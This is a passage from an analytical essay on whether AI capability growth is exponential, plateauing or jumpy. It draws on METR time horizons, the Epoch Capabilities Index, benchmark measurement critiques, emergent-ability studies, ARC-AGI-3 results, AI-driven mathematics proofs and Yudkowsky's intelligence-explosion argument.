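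Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check safety. They treat this delay as the start of the analysis, since regulators might find faster ways to test drugs. Such bottlenecks are real but can change, so it is hard to use the argument to predict when advanced AI will arrive.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models did Epoch AI's own work to the standard the group expects of an employee. Both results show that AI is still weak at such work, but neither can show a plateau,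 which would take repeated tests with successive models.

A fixed delay in adoption postpones economic change without slowing it. Suppose every company takes exactly three years to make full use of a new ability. Companies would get the benefit of late 2023's AI in late 2026 and of 2026's AI in 2029, so the benefits would grow as fast as the abilities had. For growth to be slower, the delay would have to lengthen, or organisations would have to be limited in how much change they can absorb each year. The history of electricity fits such a limit, since owners replaced factories gradually. It is less clear that the limit applies to software that can operate other software and needs no new building.

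AI research is the hardest case for the thesis, because an AI company can use its own systems without waiting for hospitals, courts or customers to adopt them. Narayanan (2026) partly concedes this in his ICML keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. But he also argued that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. A Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore arrive on the schedule of a milestone model while most workplaces looked much as they had the year before. His disagreement with the milestone forecasters would then be mainly about what happens after it arrives.

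### Stalls and slowdowns in official scenarios

Official bodies have mostly declined to pick one curve. Early in 2026, the OECD, which advises its mostly rich member countries on economic policy, published "Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030". It sets out four scenarios and treats all of them as plausible:

| Scenario | What it assumes about progress | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Little or no further improvement | Does tasks that take people hours, but still makes things up and needs detailed instructions |
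| Slows | Improvement continues in smaller steps | A more useful assistant that still depends on people for direction |
| Continues | Rapid improvement goes on | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people about a month |
| Accelerates | Improvement becomes much faster | Matches or exceeds people in most or all kinds of ability |

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with the backing of about 30 governments, similarly considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, for example because data or energy runs short. It also considers it plausible that progress will continue at its present rate, or accelerate if AI begins to speed up AI research. Its examples of what might cause a plateau concern inputs, so it makes sense to examine data, power and money before the shape of METR's curve when estimating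 how likely a plateau is.

Scenarios like these are meant to help governments prepare for several futures, but they become dated quickly. In software, AI had already passed the OECD's "stalls" level by November 2026, when METR's best result was for tasks about a week long. If progress stopped completely in December, AI in 2030 would still be better at software work than that scenario describes. The "continues" scenario is also modest compared with METR's trend, because at the growth rate since 2023, AI would reach month-long software tasks in the summer of 2027. If AI reached that level across professional work and then stopped improving for three years, it would still match the OECD's description of continued progress.

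## What capability data show about the shape of growth

A curve that fits past data closely can still predict badly, so a fairer test is to fit each curve to the early data and see which comes closest to the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes such a test on four measures of AI capability.

### Eight curves on unseen data

Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two for the study. One combines results on mathematics benchmarks, from school competition problems to the much harder FrontierMath. The other uses the second version of WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In this table, y is the measure, t is time in years and the other letters are fitted constants.

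| Curve | Formula | Growth in y |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two lines | One line for reasoning models, one for all others | Constant within each group |
| Line with at most one bend | Two joined straight segments, or one | Changes once or never |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up, faster for larger p |
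| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

In METR's case, y is the logarithm of the time horizon, so a single straight line means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially. A curve that bends upwards from that line means superexponential growth.

None of the eight curves is an S-curve, and the last five can only speed up. The two curves made of straight segments could have shown a slowdown, but the study does not test for a ceiling.

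For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024. It measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of models released in the following six months. It then added the next model to the data, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out. It also tried four ways of choosing the data, such as using only models that set a record or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

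Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had accelerated. Across the three measures, the best predictions came from using one line for reasoning models and another for the other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Very different forecasts therefore remain possible, because the two lines imply steady growth from now on, while a hyperbola implies infinite capability on a particular date.

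The two-line result also depends partly on hindsight. In June 2024, a forecaster could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, because the first ones came out that September. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the data from just before then would have underestimated the leading models that followed. Anyone who extends the present line assumes there will be no similar shift, up or down.

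WeirdML was the exception because a single straight line predicted its results best, with no sign of a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives an AI only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a speed-up hard to detect.

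The three measures that show progress speeding up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less, or not at all.

### The two slopes of the ECI

Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this analysis with data from 1 September 2026. It fitted one line to the ten non-reasoning models that set a record on release and another to the thirteen reasoning models that did.

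| | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| First and last record | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | o1-mini (September 2024), Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| Points gained per year | 6 | 14 |
| Height of the line in mid-September 2024 | 132.7 | 137.3 |

In September 2024, the gap between the lines equaled about nine months of progress at the older rate. The difference in slope has mattered more since then. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, a level the older line would not reach until 2029.

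The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models is less clear-cut than the trend lines suggest. The record ECI score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were released almost a year apart. Over the next year, the record among non-reasoning models alone rose by 11 points, up to GPT-4.5. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Companies were also expanding reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering, so we cannot tell from these data which change was responsible.

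No model in the September data had beaten Claude Fable 5 in the 12 weeks since its release. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6 in July. By late August the trend line had reached 165, 2.5 points above the record. An earlier record stood for 15 weeks in the winter of 2024–25 and growth then continued, so the current pause need not be the start of a plateau.

Epoch AI's line implies that a record-setting model released in early December 2026 would score about 169, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175. If progress had fallen back to the older rate in June, the score would be about 165.6, just inside that interval. A single new model's score would therefore be poor evidence about whether growth had slowed by more than half.

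### Why a straight line can need exponential inputs

The ECI's steady rise does not mean that AI companies are adding a steady amount of resources. Ho and colleagues plotted capability against the logarithm of computing power, and the same kind of relation can be written for effective compute E:

ECI = a + b × log₁₀(E)

Here b is the number of points the ECI gains with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows g-fold every year, the ECI rises by b × log₁₀(g) points every year, so it follows a straight line over time.

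Suppose b is 12.5 and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa assumed in his simplified model. The ECI then gains 14 points a year, as it has since 2024. Going from 150 to 175 takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute, and going from 175 to 200 takes another. If growth in effective compute fell to fourfold a year, the ECI would keep rising in a straight line, but by only 7.5 points a year, close to the rate before reasoning models.

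A straight line in ECI also corresponds to exponential growth in the odds of success on a benchmark, meaning the expected score divided by the share missed. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16. On ARC-AGI this takes about 13 ECI points, so a year's gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by about 20. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, the same gain multiplies them by three. Both figures describe the same year of progress equally well, so how large that progress appears depends heavily on the benchmark.

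### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

In METR's success curve, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, so each doubling of that time should make the task harder for AI by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from which systems had solved it, while also fitting a curve that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The curve can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can never go down.

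The relationship between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI was close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Human time is a good guide to difficulty over the whole range, but within the flat part it barely predicts which tasks an AI will fail. An AI with a 15-minute horizon therefore does only slightly better on tasks of any length than one with a 4-minute horizon, although its horizon is almost two doublings longer.

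To check that the flexible curve was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their models to four groups at a time, and predicted the results on the fifth. Their predictions beat those of a version of METR's method on all 12 scores. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agreed on the strongest systems.

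Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their work changes how to interpret METR's hours. Their direct estimates of ability match METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than their own time horizons do. METR's method uses results on all the tasks, so one unusual stretch of tasks hardly affects it. METR's horizons may therefore be better understood as ability scores labeled in hours.

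The same problem could return with longer tasks. Suppose AI ability rises at a constant rate, but beyond 40 hours each doubling of task length adds twice as much difficulty as before. The doubling time would rise from four months to eight, and the chart would show a slowdown even though AI progress had not slowed.

### The edge of METR's task set

The newest systems are also the hardest to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded task set as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and none takes more than 30. METR therefore warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A system at that level passes most of the tasks, so its horizon depends on a few results from the longest tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve.

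In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry worked out how much this matters for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column converts each change into months of progress at the growth rate since 2023.

| Change to the analysis | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Months of progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 0 |
| Cap every task's length at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours | 1 |
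| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | 2 |
| Correct for errors in human times | About 8.5 hours, very uncertain | 2 |
| Use another reasonable success curve | As low as 8 hours | Up to 3 |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7.2 hours | 3 |

In the third row, the AI does better but gets a shorter horizon because of how METR fits its curve. The curve predicts near-perfect success on trivial tasks. When an AI fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon again.

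Most of these changes reduce the horizons of recent systems more than those of older ones, so METR's published figures may modestly exaggerate the acceleration. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled almost eight times, and none of the changes removes more than about three-quarters of a doubling, so any one of them would lengthen the estimated doubling time by at most about 10%. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method.

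The lengths of the long tasks are less reliable, because METR estimated most of them instead of timing people. Barry estimated that 80% of METR's guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa reports a colleague's warning that a consistent error in the lengths of the long tasks would distort the estimated acceleration in 2025. The lengths could also be too short, because METR ignores the time people spend on failed attempts.

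*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the best systems' horizons fell in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could have raised its score by training on similar problems, even without meaning to. A reply to the post notes that the exponential trend rests on six years of results and also on other sets of tasks, which supports the overall trend more than the latest measurement.

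METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, and it found that AI systems perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. METR reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. If those shorter horizons grow at the software rate, they are about two years behind. METR also found similar exponential trends across several fields, which suggests that the gap affects when advanced AI arrives more than the shape of growth.

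The meaning of a horizon longer than a month is unclear, because most projects of that length involve other people, while METR's tasks in January 2026 were all self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular advice from a manager, or that it can do one entirely alone. Kwa sees no right answer, because METR had no tasks that involved talking to a person during the work.

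### Lewis's case against every scale

Better tasks and statistics would fix many of these problems, but Lewis argues that they would still not show whether AI capability is growing exponentially, because no scale measures capability in equal steps the way a thermometer measures temperature.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* notes that an AI that solves half of FrontierMath's 300 problems is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third. The scores rank the two systems but don't measure how much better one is at mathematics. Similarly, someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

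The ECI puts every benchmark on one scale, but this does not solve the problem, because the intervals between scores come from its formula. The formula assumes that the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, relates capability to the score on every benchmark. Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits the data almost exactly as well (R² is 0.868 for one curve and 0.864 for the other). He considers the choice between them fairly harmless, since replacing every ECI score with the system's rank gives a similar picture. His main objection is to assuming one shape for all benchmarks. Without that assumption, the scores determine little more than the order of the systems.

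People's impressions of new models do not establish the shape of capability growth. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump. No independent measure of capability could show whether the estimate or the impressions were right.

Hours have equal intervals and a true zero, but Lewis objects that treating them as units of capability gives absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so on this scale a minor update added more capability than the entire earlier history of AI. Any quantity that more than doubles likewise gains more than its entire previous total.

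He suggests that the exponential may come from how the time people need grows with difficulty, rather than from how AI improves. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, an AI that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing time horizon. Psychologists often find this kind of multiplying pattern in how long people take to answer test questions. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself.

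### Was the 2024 acceleration real?

Lewis also gives a reason to doubt the acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. They separate AI systems more sharply than older benchmarks do, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. Test developers had started to measure what reasoning models were good at, which could make steady progress look faster.

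METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. About a quarter are single actions that take people seconds, and most of the rest are projects with many steps. Small improvements in reliability matter far more in long projects. If an AI's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing 50 steps in a row rises from 8% to 36%. The acceleration in METR's data begins at about the time AI systems had mastered the single actions and started to make progress on the projects.

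This explanation also fits WeirdML, the one measure that did not speed up, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope. Epoch AI's explanation fits it just as well. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis cannot show which is right, because their model gives every task the same slope and so could not reveal the difference Lewis suspects.

Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive. Benchmarks may really have become sharper, and the ECI's formula may have corrected for this properly. He did not recalculate the index with only older or only newer benchmarks, which would be a useful test, though it would leave less data in which to find a break. Until someone does this, the ECI and METR's trend should not be treated as two independent confirmations that AI progress sped up in 2024.

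### What is left of "exponential" and "plateau"

If Lewis is right, many arguments about the shape of growth are partly arguments about units. A logistic curve with ceiling K shows this most clearly. In hours, it flattens as the horizon h approaches K. But if someone plots

log(h / (K − h))

instead of h, the same curve becomes a straight line that rises forever. An exponential becomes a straight line when plotted as log(h). A person who draws either line can truthfully say that progress is steady on the chosen scale.

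Some claims survive any change of scale:

| Claim | Does it need a scale with equal intervals? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | No, only an order |
| The time horizon on METR's tasks has grown exponentially | No, it is a claim about hours |
| AI capability is growing exponentially | Yes |
| Progress is slower than it was last year | Yes, unless the claim names a measure |
| New systems are no better than old ones at anything | No, this would be a plateau on every scale |

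A smooth change of scale can turn a gradually accelerating curve into a straight line, but it cannot remove a sharp bend. It multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. The exception is a scale that has its own bend at the same level, which Lewis suspects is true of the ECI and METR's task set.

Leaving "capability" undefined weakens the plateau argument more than the exponential one. METR's trend can be restated as a claim about hours of work and still be informative, since people know how long a working week is. A forecast that capability will level off is informative only if it names a measure and a ceiling. Ge and colleagues named both, so later measurements could count against their curve.

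### Dates instead of scales

Forecasters can avoid much of this by predicting when something observable will happen. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, for example, implies that no AI will ever complete half of all 100-hour tasks. If one does, the curve is wrong, whatever units it is plotted in. Forecasters can check even an ECI forecast this way, because Epoch AI publishes curves that convert each ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark.

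A forecaster's date depends on whether they extend the trend as a straight line in hours or in the logarithm of hours. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 2 hours in April 2025, and about a year later Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours. If the horizon keeps growing by 14 hours a year, it will reach a working month of 167 hours in early 2037. If it keeps doubling three times a year, it will get there in the middle of 2027.

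Past data can help forecasters choose between these scales, even if they don't show that either scale has equal intervals of capability. METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves for systems released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. Epoch AI's test is more demanding because it scores predictions of later results. A scale on which straight lines have predicted well is useful for forecasting even if its intervals are uneven.

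Lewis accepts extending a trend up to a chosen threshold, but he observes that the claim about the world then depends on what happens at that threshold. METR's trend cannot show which time horizon would let a company replace its programmers, and Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of that horizon differed by a factor of 80.

Lewis recommends arguing about specific indicators, which for cybersecurity might be the number of incidents or the price of insurance. For AI in general, he thinks economic measures are the least bad, because people already know why a doubling of unemployment would matter. But he acknowledges that these measures lag, so a forecaster who relied on them alone could fail to notice a rapid change in AI research until well after it had begun.

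## Whether abilities arrive smoothly or in jumps

A tier in a milestone model could be a cutoff on a smooth trend, like the voting age, or it could mark a real break, like the boiling point of water. Neither METR's time horizon nor the ECI has shown a large break at any level of ability so far. The biggest step in the ECI came with the first reasoning models and equaled about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. People who use AI often describe sudden changes in what it can do for them, but steady improvement can also produce such changes.

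### How small gains become sudden usefulness

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time, because 0.95^100 is about 0.006. At 99% reliability per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time.

In the table below, the AI's error rate starts at 5% per step and halves every four months.

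| Months | Error rate per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% | 0% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% | 0% |
| 12 | 0.63% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.31% | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 20 | 0.16% | 98% | 86% | 21% |
| 24 | 0.08% | 99% | 92% | 46% |

The AI's error rate per step halves every four months throughout, but an employer who needs nine successes in ten has little use for the AI on 100-step tasks until almost the end of the second year. The number of steps at which the AI succeeds half the time is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, so it doubles every four months. A steady fall in errors is therefore one possible source of METR's exponential trend.

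Early progress is also easy to miss. If an evaluator gives the AI eight attempts at the 100-step task in month 0, all eight will fail 95% of the time, which is the same result an AI with no ability would get.

Real tasks usually allow some recovery from mistakes, and the ability to recover can matter more than accuracy. If an AI with a 5% error rate learns to notice and fix nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.5% of its steps end in a lasting error, and its success on the 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 61%. An AI that quickly learned to correct itself would improve on every long task at once. Self-correction is therefore a more plausible cause of a real jump than new knowledge.

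### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, appeared only in language models above a certain size, and called these abilities "emergent". Smaller models did no better than chance, but scores rose steeply once models passed that size. If most abilities worked like this, nobody could use smaller models to forecast what the next one would do.

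Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the sudden jumps might be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the jumps appeared when answers were scored as all or nothing, while the probability that a model gave to each correct piece of an answer improved smoothly. The arithmetic is the same as for long tasks. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%.

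Smoother scoring did not remove every jump. Du and colleagues plotted models' abilities against their average error in predicting text, instead of their size, and found that some abilities appeared only once the error fell below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their finding that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed how both sides could be partly right. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values. At many sizes they fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size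 could have seen a sudden jump if the model at one size happened to fail and the model at the next happened to succeed.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error. Two groups also appeared in a larger language model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers reset its final layers 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. All the copies of a model three times the size learned the format.

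*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar jumps during training. Models gained an ability abruptly when they learned which earlier words to attend to, and the timing varied from run to run.

This work settles part of the dispute by showing that all-or-nothing scoring creates some of the apparent jumps, but that a single model can also acquire a narrow skill abruptly, at a time that depends partly on chance. An Automated Coder (AC) needs a great many such skills, and if they arrive at different times, overall ability rises gradually. The AC tier would arrive suddenly only if much of the work depended on one missing skill. The experiments used small models, so they cannot show how broad a skill a leading model could gain in one step.

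### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. By that measure, its models gained about 16 points a year until Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, scored about 8 points higher, or half a year's progress at the old rate.

Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration depends on where the new trend starts. Growth became 4.3 times as fast if the trend starts with Opus 4.6, but 1.9 times as fast if it starts one model earlier, with Opus 4.5. Two or three models are too few to establish a new rate.

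Mythos Preview's size could explain the jump. It reportedly belongs to a new class of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus series. If tenfold effective compute adds 12.5 points, as in the earlier worked example, a gain of 8 points requires 4.4 times as much effective compute. Ordinary growth over two months multiplies it by about 1.5, so Mythos Preview would need roughly three times the effective compute that the trend implied. A company can achieve this by putting more of its chips into one training run, without any sudden growth in its chip supply. But outsiders don't know how much computation Anthropic used. Greenblatt guessed about 10^27 operations, which would be close to the industry's long-run trend.

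If Anthropic had announced the same model four months later, it would have been almost exactly on the old trend.

Later models are a better test, because a lasting acceleration would have kept them above the trend line. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on Anthropic's earlier trend. By late August, the highest score on Epoch AI's index had also fallen below the trend line. METR's figures are inconclusive, because its interval for Mythos Preview includes both the roughly 17-hour horizon its trend implied and one twice as long. The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was a large model that arrived early.

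### ARC-AGI-3

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was much steeper. This test, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored below 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that it reached 100% only on the adapted one.

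The scoring rule makes progress look more sudden than it was. For each completed level, the score is

(human actions / AI's actions)²

up to a maximum of 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the example of an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline and keeps 25% of the credit. At five times as many it keeps 4%, and at ten times 1%. An AI could therefore halve its wasted effort, from ten times the human figure to five, and gain only three points.

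Taking the square root of the scores gives a rough idea of the underlying trend. If both systems had finished every level, GPT-5.5's 0.4% would mean it took about 16 times as many actions as a person, and Astra's 62.7% would mean it took 1.3 times as many. A twelvefold improvement within about half a year is still very fast. The real change was probably less smooth than this, because weaker systems lost most of their points on levels they never finished.

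Another part of the rise came from the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages in long games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

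The setup cannot fully explain Astra's lead over Sol, since Astra scored far higher on both versions. But Astra's own results suggest that scores rise gradually as the model reasons for longer. On the standard setup, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum.

Practice on similar puzzles may also have helped. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that training on many similar tasks had already inflated scores on the two earlier ARC tests, perhaps without intent to cheat. The new test has 25 public games that developers can study, but the games used for official scores are private. Specialised systems have also done well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that had to run offline on a single graphics chip. The jump is therefore better evidence about this kind of puzzle than about AI in general.

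### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest candidate for a jump is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. AI was responsible for most of the increase. According to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), people working without AI resolved seven of the 95 problems in the top 300 that were resolved in 2026.

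AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used problems listed on Wikipedia to estimate that, before this, notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, one problem from a list of 100 would be resolved every year and a half. The recent pace was about 90 times as fast.

The ability behind these results had been growing for years. djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked language models for being unable to multiply reliably. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. None of this progress appeared in a count of solved open problems, because the list contains only problems that people have failed to solve. An AI can improve from primary school level to that of a good professor and solve hardly any of them. Once it passes the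 best mathematicians, it can start solving the problems that have accumulated just beyond human reach.

AI can also attempt many open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 of them and in October published results on 372. Each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost $100 to $1,000, by the paper's very rough estimate. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It produced nothing publishable on more than nine-tenths of the 4,000, as one would expect if problems vary widely in difficulty and the model had made progress only on the easier ones.

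A steady rise in ability could therefore produce a wave of proofs, though perhaps not such a short one. On a benchmark with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's, a year of progress on the ECI multiplies the odds of success by about 20. At that rate, going from solving 1 problem in 100 to solving 32 in 100 would take about 15 months, because it multiplies the odds by 47.

The actual wave took six. Mathematical ability may have grown faster than ability in general, or the problems may be unusually similar in difficulty. Companies may also have started trying seriously only in 2026. Cost was not much of an obstacle by then. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's announcement that the computing for ten major results in August cost about $2,000 in total.

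Even the most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, followed a partial result, though by only about six weeks. The hypothesis states that the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had never excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width beside that line. In October, OpenAI's model excluded them from a quarter of the region where they could lie. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models.

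### Jumps in what outsiders see

Outsiders learn about AI progress mainly from releases and announcements, which come at irregular intervals. Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily by 14 ECI points a year, but the company releases a model only every seven months. The public then sees no progress for seven months, followed by a jump of 8 points, as large as the one at Mythos Preview. The slope over several years is still right, unless the delay before release changes. A company that started releasing models sooner would seem to speed up even if its research had not.

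Several of the mathematical results came from models that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI published its ten August results before it released Astra, and the 372 results in October came from another unreleased model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The public saw these results before independent testers could place the models on any trend.

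Independent measurement has gaps too. METR warns readers not to treat its published horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 METR had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR (2026) disclosed that when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation.

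Tests with a fixed top score can hide jumps as well as create them. Results on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost no successes to full marks on the adapted setup in eight months, so that setup can no longer show whether the next model is slightly or vastly better.

### Yudkowsky's argument for an abrupt takeoff

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the central question is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve AI. His case for an abrupt takeoff does not depend on jumps in test scores.

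A simple calculation shows why this return matters so much. Suppose each improvement makes the AI good enough to find r further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

if r is below 1. When r is 0.5 the total is 2 improvements, when r is 0.9 it is 10, and when r is 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above the total has no limit. The same arithmetic governs a nuclear chain reaction. r can rise smoothly from 0.9 to 1.1 while the outcome changes from a modest boost to runaway growth, until something else, such as the supply of chips, holds it back.

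Yudkowsky argues partly from human evolution that the return could be high. Over a few million years, natural selection kept enlarging the brains of human ancestors. Bigger brains use a lot of energy, so the benefits of extra intelligence must have kept outweighing that energy use, which suggests that improvements to minds did not quickly become too hard to find. Evolution also lacked the feedback an AI would have, because smarter apes did not redesign their own brains. Christiano's reply about what evolution was selecting for weakens this comparison and leaves the value of r open. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as formulas and check them against history.

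Mythos Preview, ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical results provide little evidence about r. Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human work, not to help from earlier models, so the jump does not show AI improving AI. Past smooth trends are not strong evidence against Yudkowsky either, because an AI industry with r at 0.3 or 0.5 would also progress smoothly. To test his argument, researchers need to measure whether each gain makes the next one come sooner.

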